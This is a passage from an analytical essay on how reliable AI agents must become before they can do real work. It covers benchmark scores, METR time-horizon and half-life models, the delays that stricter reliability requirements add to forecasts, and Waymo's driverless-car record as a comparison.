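The ten benchmarks also leave out τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service test from the same family as the banking test. The essay's author writes that no model comes close to 90% on any of the ten, but agents had already done much better on the telecom test, in which the agent and the customer work together to fix problems with a phone service. Barres, who helped create τ²-Bench, dates its release to June 2025. Willison quotes an independently measured score of 93% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 99.3%. Agents can evidently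 score above 90% on a well-defined service job, at least in simulation, while they struggle with a bank's disorganised documents.

### The weaker case that agents will stay unreliable

*AI's Reliability Gap* admits that nobody can make the second claim with real confidence, but supports it with reasons to expect slower progress in general. Test scores tend to rise steadily only when computing power grows exponentially. Effective computing power, which includes gains from better methods, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022 by the essay's estimate, yet agents are still unreliable. Investors may not pay for growth on that scale much longer, and electricity may run short. Cheaper open models could also take customers from the companies that pay for the most advanced research.

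These are reasons to doubt that capability will keep rising at its recent pace. A slowdown would delay dependable agents too, but these reasons don't show that reliability is the bottleneck. To show that reliability lags behind capability, the author compares the banking test and FACTS with a broad index of AI capability, on which models improved faster. But both measures of "reliability" are average success rates, and the banking test is itself part of the capability index. The comparison suggests that models were improving more slowly on realistic work than on other tests, but it doesn't show whether they were becoming more dependable at what they could already do.

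The author put particular weight on the Trump administration's suspension of foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June, which in practice cut off access for everyone. The author thought later models might reach only a few licensed users, which would make it impossible to automate office work. This fear has not come true so far. The AA-Briefcase leaderboard lists three newer Claude models with September release dates, including a successor to Fable 5.

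The argument about training has held up better. Much recent progress has come from letting models attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Much office work has no such check, customers disagree about what a good result is, and the task may have changed by the time training ends. The later gains in banking and spreadsheet analysis do not refute this, because the answers in both tests can be checked. They show that the method is useful well beyond mathematics and programming, and many office tasks could be set up similarly.

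The essay's conclusion covers "the foreseeable future", which could mean five years or twenty, and the author mentions both five and ten years when wondering whether the evidence will change. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but someone who expects such AI in 2040 could accept every figure in the essay.

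## How much reliability a forecast needs and how that moves its date

Required reliability varies greatly from job to job, so forecasters must first determine the success rate a job needs. They can then estimate when agents will reach it, assuming agents keep improving at a known pace.

### What a job requires

Suppose an agent does a job and nobody checks the results. Each correct result is worth *V*, and each wrong one costs *L*. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, using it pays on average when

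*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*)

If an airline saved $5 each time an AI agent handled a refund correctly and spent $45 fixing each wrong one, the agent would need a success rate above 90% to save money. If the agent could also delete the booking database, at a cost of $500,000, the airline could afford that mistake only about once in 100,000 refunds, even if the agent made no other mistakes. Employees make mistakes too, so the real requirement would be a little lower.

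In a January post on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) wrote that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. These are tasks where errors matter and people can't easily check the result. By the formula above, a requirement of 98% means an error costs 49 times as much as a success saves.

When users can check results cheaply and reliably, they can throw away the wrong ones, so a failure costs only the price of the attempt. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. The agent is worth using when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*, where *V* is the value of a success. Someone who would pay $10,000 for a proof, and can buy attempts at $300 each, needs a success rate above 3%.

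Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of this kind. The organisation, which measures AI progress, asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to pick his favourite significant and difficult problems from the hundreds of Paul Erdős's problems that were still unsolved, and he chose 68. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that a program could check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

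Epoch's researchers also made further attempts with Astra, with bigger budgets and various set-ups. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

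All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $5,400, so nearly all the money went on failed attempts. The failed attempts did no harm beyond their cost, because the checker rejected them.

A 3% success rate would be far too low for a call centre, but here it produced results that Bloom thought would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. The Lean requirement also made the test harder. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version of that proof ran to 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by various sources, many of them in a batch of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

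A low success rate is therefore a weak objection to a capability forecast when a program can check the work. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the early results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, which requires only one example.

### How small errors add up

Most jobs have no proof checker, and many consist of a long series of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right (0.99^100). To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of the steps right. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly reported that agents of the time often seemed to have the skill for each step but struggled to string the steps together.

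This arithmetic applies only when one bad step ruins the whole task. If an agent gets 99% of invoices right, the roughly one in 100 it gets wrong won't spoil the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same distinction. It counts debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem, as one long task, but it does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

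The arithmetic also assumes that nobody corrects errors. Programmers often make mistakes and still finish their programs, because they run the code, see what went wrong and fix it. If an agent catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Errors aren't independent either. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it finishes about 57% of the 100-step tasks. One error can also cause others, as when an agent misreads a file early on and bases the rest of its work on the misreading. Hardly any real task meets all the assumptions behind the 37% figure, so it is best treated as a warning that small error rates matter.

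### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the compounding argument into a formula that he could compare with METR's data. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however far it has got. He measured the minutes by how long a person would take. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an agent's 50% horizon, *h*, works like a half-life:

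success rate on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Turned round, the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

The 80% horizon is then 0.32*h*, or about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about *h*/69.

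Ord's formula fit his AI data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. The formula fit human performance much worse. Human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. A constant hazard rate would give a success rate of 0.4% at twelve hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) He thought people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or the average might hide differences between testers.

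METR's January update of its test suite (2026) lists a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. Ord's formula implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a measured figure of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon was therefore nearly eleven times as long as the 80% horizon, rather than about three times as the formula implies.

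Some of that gap came from the way METR analysed its data. The 289-minute estimate had a margin of error from 110 minutes to 21 hours. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also described a statistical mistake, by then corrected, that had generally lowered 80% horizons. The curve METR fits is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. With the data altered so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this only improved its record. On the original data, with the statistical mistake corrected, Opus 4.6 still had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

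By then Ord had given up the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), credits an analysis by Hamilton (2026) with changing his mind. Gus Hamilton compared AI agents with large, long-lived mammals, which have so many cells that cancer ought to kill them young. They probably survive because they evolved better ways of correcting errors, and he wanted to know whether agents had anything similar. He fitted a more flexible curve with one extra number, *b*:

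success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*b*)

This is Ord's original formula when *b* is 1, and the hazard rate falls as the task goes on when *b* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *b* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *b* at 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 44 minutes, much closer to the measured 27. The same change shortens its 99% horizon from four minutes to 15 seconds. Agents with a falling hazard rate do better than Ord first thought on very long tasks but worse on short ones, which matter most to anyone who needs 99% reliability.

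### Hard tasks or hard stretches?

An agent's hazard rate can appear to fall over time even if the agent gets no safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and the hazard rate on each task is constant. The average success rate is then 74% on 20-minute tasks, 47% on two-hour tasks and 44% on four-hour tasks. The hazard rate seems to fall steeply because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by the two-hour mark. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

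Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no amount of data on average success rates can separate these explanations. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help, because an agent that finds some tasks inherently hard will tend to fail the same ones every time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's public data and found no clear evidence, for any model, that the hazard rate falls within a task. For the five strongest models in the older data, the evidence was against a falling rate. In the newer data, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Zhao's conclusions also rest on several assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer.

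METR's figures for GPT-5 are simpler and more useful to a buyer. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times, so if the half-life formula held for each task separately, GPT-5 would have always succeeded on at most one in fifteen of these tasks.

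An agent with a 50% success rate may already be reliable on a good part of the work, and a company that can identify that part doesn't have to wait for the average to reach 99%. It would need more than six runs per task to do so, though, since six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of more than a third.

Requiring repeated success also shortens the horizon less than one might expect. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. On average, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if attempts were independent and all tasks of a given length had the same odds of success.

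### From a success rate to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, a stricter requirement becomes a delay. Suppose a forecaster expects agents to manage eight-hour tasks half the time by a certain date, but the job requires 99%. On the half-life model, agents will reach 99% on eight-hour tasks when their 50% horizon is 69 times eight hours, or about 14 working weeks. Getting from eight hours to 14 weeks takes 6.1 doublings. In general,

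delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ horizon at the required rate)

The half-life model is the optimistic version, because it understates the gap that METR measured for Opus 4.5. METR's own curve has the form

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 289 and 27 minutes imply a *β* of about 0.58. The table gives the delay on both curves, first for a doubling time of four months and then for one of seven:

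| Required success rate | Half-life model: horizon shorter by | Delay | METR's curve for Opus 4.5: horizon shorter by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 times | 7 or 11 months | 11 times | 14 or 24 months |
| 90% | 7 times | 11 or 19 months | 43 times | 22 or 38 months |
| 99% | 69 times | 2 or 3.6 years | 2,600 times | 3.8 or 6.6 years |
| 99.9% | 690 times | 3.1 or 5.5 years | 135,000 times | 5.7 or 9.9 years |

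The lower right of the table is far beyond anything METR has measured. It implies that Opus 4.5 could do tasks with 99% reliability only if they took a person less than seven seconds. Ord found that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20, and he called these horizons "deeply uncertain". But because growth has been exponential, even a twentyfold difference moves the date by only about a year and a half (4.3 doublings at four months each).

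The pace of doubling matters just as much. METR's original paper (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025. In its January update, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account based on a report in The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

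If we take these figures at face value and assume that the working week is a 50% horizon, we can estimate when agents would meet a more demanding standard of 99% success on tasks that take a person eight hours. On the half-life model, a 40-hour horizon at 50% means 35 minutes at 99%. Reaching eight hours takes 3.8 more doublings, so agents would get there around the beginning of 2028. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon starts at less than a minute and would reach eight hours in the summer of 2029. With a doubling time of seven months, the two dates become early 2029 and early 2032. All these dates are for tidy test tasks, and messier work would take longer.

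All these dates depend on the trend continuing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that the fast pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If Faisal's figure is right, the slowdown had not come by November. Growth could also speed up. METR's post on limitations points out that the AI Futures Project's model is extremely sensitive to how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and there is little data on this. Changing that one setting moves the arrival of the automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, a bigger shift than any in the table.

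The calculation also assumes that horizons at stricter reliability levels grow as fast as the 50% horizon. That held in the original data, where the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Opus 4.5 looked like an exception because its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Reliability has since caught up, at least at the 80% level, where the METR line that Naam reproduces reaches four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

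### When a delay becomes a ceiling

If agents fail some fraction of tasks no matter how short the tasks are or how good the models become, a strict enough reliability requirement will never be met, rather than just being met later. METR's March note tried a curve with this property, multiplying every success rate by 0.995 so that an agent fails at least one task in 200. The number is loosely based on research suggesting that people fail one trivial task in every 100 to 200.

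If the half-life model has the same kind of ceiling, its 99% horizon depends heavily on where that ceiling is. With a ceiling of 99.5%, the 99% horizon is about *h*/138 instead of *h*/69, so reaching a given horizon takes one more doubling of *h*. With a ceiling of 98%, there is no 99% horizon, however large *h* becomes. A forecaster who needed 99% reliability would then have to conclude that this method can't reach it, rather than that it will arrive two years later.

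Some causes of failure could limit how reliable agents can become. If a customer's request has two reasonable meanings, even a more capable agent can't work out the right one from the words alone, though it can ask. A tool may return false information that the agent has no way to check. And for work that nobody can score, developers may lack a training signal that would remove the last few errors.

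Failure rates on short tasks offer a way to tell whether reliability is merely delayed or has reached a ceiling. Under the half-life model, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon fails about 1.1% of ten-minute tasks, and one with a twenty-hour horizon fails about 0.6%. With Hamilton's *b* of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon would remove about a third of the failures instead of half. Either way, the failure rate should keep falling with every generation. If it stayed at 1% through three or four doublings, that would be strong evidence of a ceiling.

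A service can be more reliable than the agent it uses, even if the agent stops improving. People fail trivial tasks too, and banks still process payments accurately because somebody checks the figures. If an agent never gets past 98% reliability but a reviewer catches nine in ten of its failures, the service can be right 99.8% of the time. But the reviewer has to notice the mistakes the agent misses, and a second copy of the same model may not.

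### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. In its post on limitations, METR explains that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Its whole suite has 228 tasks, which range from a few seconds to more than 20 hours long. The rule for showing 99% reliability by testing also gives 300, but running one task 300 times would not be enough, because the test has to include the kind of task the agent fails at.

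Long tasks are scarce and slow to measure. Only 31 in the suite take a person eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for just five of them and relies on estimates for the other 26. In its March note, METR found that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. One expert would need 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to complete 300 eight-hour tasks once each.

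Faulty tasks also make high reliability hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks have a broken scoring program or an impossible instruction, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same flaws would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

METR's curve can't make up for the missing measurements either. It has only two parameters, so results at one end affect the fit at the other, and a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR expects that horizons at higher success rates would show a similar trend if anyone could measure them. That is a reasonable guess from two thresholds, but any date for 99% reliability on day-long tasks depends on it. Even the 50% horizon was uncertain for the strongest models on this suite, since METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

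### How reliable does an AI researcher have to be?

Forecasts of very rapid progress depend on AI taking over AI research. Research is unusually tolerant of failure, because most ideas fail anyway and an experiment can often show which ones. The cost of checking therefore matters more than the success rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher 60 minutes, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the researcher needs *r* minutes to check the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. The average time is then

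*r* + 60(1 − *p*) minutes

If checking takes ten minutes, an agent that is right 80% of the time cuts an hour-long task to 22 minutes on average, and one that is right 99% of the time cuts it to just under 11. Even a 50% agent saves 20 minutes. But if checking takes 50 minutes, the 80% agent is worse than no agent, because checking its work and redoing the failures takes an average of 62 minutes.

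The formula simplifies real projects. METR notes in its post on limitations that an agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time. Converting a time horizon into a research speed-up requires measuring how long researchers spend writing instructions, waiting and checking.

METR tested agents on a research task that is fairly easy to score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent about $2,500 of working time for each further 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and asked at what budget a person would become the better buy. The answers ranged from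 $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Even though the task is scored by time, someone had to check carefully to find that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

Naam infers from figures that OpenAI published in September and updated in November that its models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes. He had already adjusted the 16-minute figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's tests and a general index of AI capability are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

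Part of this difference probably comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore count as more than two hours on METR's scale. The remaining gap would then be only three- or fourfold, or about two doublings.

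If the full 33-fold gap is real, closing it would take five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months and about three years if each takes seven. That calculation works only if horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests. Naam says they don't, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is the most serious part of his case, because the delay isn't fixed if the gap keeps widening. However, four months is a short period, and success rates in daily use are hard to compare over time because researchers tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hold the success rate down.

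METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace and Naam's finding can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A laboratory whose researchers can quickly spot a bad result could gain a great deal from agents that are dependable for only 16 minutes at a time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Zvi stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He also notes that METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the old pace and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

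The forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 requires more reliability, because a company would have to rely on AI alone to decide which results are good and what to try next. No program can score most of those decisions. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Unreleased models may be better at both tasks. Until a model is, people will have to do the checking, and the time this takes will limit how much faster research can go.

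## From demonstration to dependable service: driverless cars and AI-written software

Trends in test scores can only suggest how long AI agents will take to go from working sometimes to working nearly always. Driverless cars have already made much of that transition. They rely on learned systems and act without anyone checking each decision first, and companies have been announcing dates for their arrival for more than ten years. AI-written software has a shorter and messier record, but it bears on the common complaint that if AI writes so much of the code, programs should have stopped crashing by now.

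### What companies predicted

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, traces the first demonstrations of driverless cars to the 1980s. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he mentioned a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. He also recalled riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the Google project that later became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he thought at the time that the technology was very close.

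One perfect ride is hardly any evidence of reliability. By the rule that testers use for clean records, it is compatible with a car that fails on 19 rides out of 20. The companies had seen many more rides than that, and they were still too optimistic:

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within about five years | Some Phoenix residents began riding in 2017, with a safety driver; driverless rides opened to the public there in 2020 |
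| Ford, 2016 | A high-volume driverless car in ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |
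| Waymo, 2025 | On a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026 | "Over half a million" in mid-November 2026 |

Brin's forecast held up best because it was the least demanding. A few hundred people in one suburb were enough to make it roughly true. Musk forecast a million cars, but more than six years later Waymo's whole fleet numbered 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Tesla has made much slower progress than Waymo. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported in 2026 that Tesla's service still ran only in Austin and that few of its cars operated without a human backup.

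Well-known failed forecasts are a biased sample of all forecasts, and a company that needs investors has a reason to announce an early date. A company can also start a service before the service is dependable enough to keep running, as Cruise did. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a human operator.

### From ten thousand rides a week to half a million

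After the long wait, Waymo's service grew very quickly:

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

Between May 2023 and April 2025, Waymo's rides doubled about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extended that trend and concluded that Waymo would more than likely reach a million rides a week by early 2026. In February 2026 it had barely reached 400,000. Waymo (2025) was more cautious, describing itself in its review of the year as on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. But to get there from its mid-November level, it would have to nearly double its rides in the last six weeks of the year.

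Waymo's rides have probably grown more than the November statement suggests. FutureSearch, which tracks the forecast, notes that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But Waymo drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger, so miles are an imperfect guide to rides.

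Waymo's likely miss may reflect too few cars rather than unreliable driving. Half a million rides a week from 4,488 cars is about 16 rides per car per day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take about 9,000 cars, twice as many as Waymo has. Oh reported for Sherwood News that the fleet had just over 3,000 cars in December 2025, so the company would have had to triple it in a year. AI agents don't face this limit, because a company with enough computing power can start another copy of a model in seconds.

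Even at 6 million miles a week, Waymo accounts for only about one in every ten thousand miles Americans drive. When Patel said self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was nowhere near finished, because he takes "self-driving" to mean a world in which people don't need a driver's licence.

### How safe the cars are

On crashes, the record is very good. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers, based on crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver:

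| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first line amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's safety figures have been peer reviewed at two earlier stages, which matters because a company's own figures deserve suspicion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both studies, which Kusano and other Waymo researchers wrote. Over the first 7.1 million miles, the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. The second study covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek gives the second study's headline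 figure as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

Insurance claims offer a way to check the safety of driverless cars without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

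The percentages depend a good deal on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes is similar across the five areas it reports, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, because Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. The reduction in injury crashes is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Reductions of this size leave little doubt that the cars are safer than average drivers on these streets.

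The evidence on deaths and freeways is less certain. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet must drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below average. Waymo passed that distance only this year. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars are restricted to urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

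Crash counts can rise even as the crash rate falls. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile was falling. The total rose because there were more cars. People who judge a technology by how often they hear about its failures will tend to think it is getting worse whenever it spreads faster than it improves.

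### The construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 incidents around construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). A passenger in one incident told CBS News that his car sped up past the construction signs while police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and recalled nearly 3,900 of them in June to change the software.

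The problem recurred after Waymo's cars returned to the freeways. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrections for the ones in May. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country too. It had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

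Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, and most of the violations under review had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

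Waymo hasn't published a technical account of either problem, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault was in a learned part of the system or in ordinary code. But repairs that don't hold are to be expected in a learned system. "A closed lane" has no exact definition, since crews mark closures with cones, signs, lights, parked trucks or a person waving a flag. A car that has learned to recognise last spring's closures may miss one laid out differently.

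None of these freeway incidents appears in the crash table because, by Waymo's account, there were no injuries or collisions. The cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still make a mistake that almost any human driver would avoid. Regulators and passengers care about both average safety and mistakes of this kind, so a low average failure rate wasn't enough to keep the cars on the freeway.

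### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the long wait to what he calls a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% has two, and so on. He told Patel that every nine takes about the same amount of work, so a demonstration that succeeds nine times in ten completes only the first of several roughly equal steps. He said that during his five years at Tesla the team got through two or three nines and still had more to go.

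Put as a formula, if each nine takes *c* years, then after *t* years

failure rate = starting failure rate × 10^(−*t*/*c*)

This is encouraging because each equal amount of work removes 90% of the remaining failures, so the failure rate keeps falling exponentially. Rabanser and colleagues expect much the same of AI agents. The discouraging part is how many of these steps remain after a good demonstration, when people who have seen it will assume that most of the work is over.

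We can check the claim roughly against Waymo's dates. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, which is once every 80,000 trips if a trip is five miles. Suppose the 2014 car failed on one trip in ten. Its failure rate would have had to fall by a factor of 8,000, or 3.9 nines, to match a human driver's. At Tesla's pace of two or three nines in five years, that would take six and a half to ten years, putting the date between 2020 and 2024. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and was giving 10,000 rides a week by May 2023.

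The match is encouraging, but it depends on using one company's pace to predict another's progress and on a guess at the starting failure rate. Karpathy wasn't sure whether Tesla had achieved two nines or three, a tenfold difference in failure rate.

Waymo's later record fits less well. Its rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate over the first 7.1 million miles and 82% below it over 271 million. The two studies used somewhat different benchmarks, but another nine, a tenfold reduction in crashes, would have brought the figure to about 98%. More than two years of well-funded work produced nothing close to that. Serious injuries did fall further, from 85% to 95% below the human rate, although three crashes are too few to measure a trend.

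One reason is that a driverless car can't prevent every crash it is in. Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, and 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, in which one vehicle hits the back of another. These are down by only 48%. In crashes that involve no other vehicle, and so no other driver who could be at fault, Waymo had two against an expected 72. Better driving software may therefore be unable to prevent many of the remaining crashes.

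The other reason is that Waymo spent its effort on driving in more places. Waymo (2026) counted six metropolitan areas in February, and by November it had 13, or 15 by Potter's count in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Each new kind of road brings back failures that the company had already removed elsewhere. Karpathy's rule assumes that the job stays the same while engineers work through the nines, but a company that has passed the required reliability on one job will usually prefer to start on the next.

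### How far driving is a fair comparison

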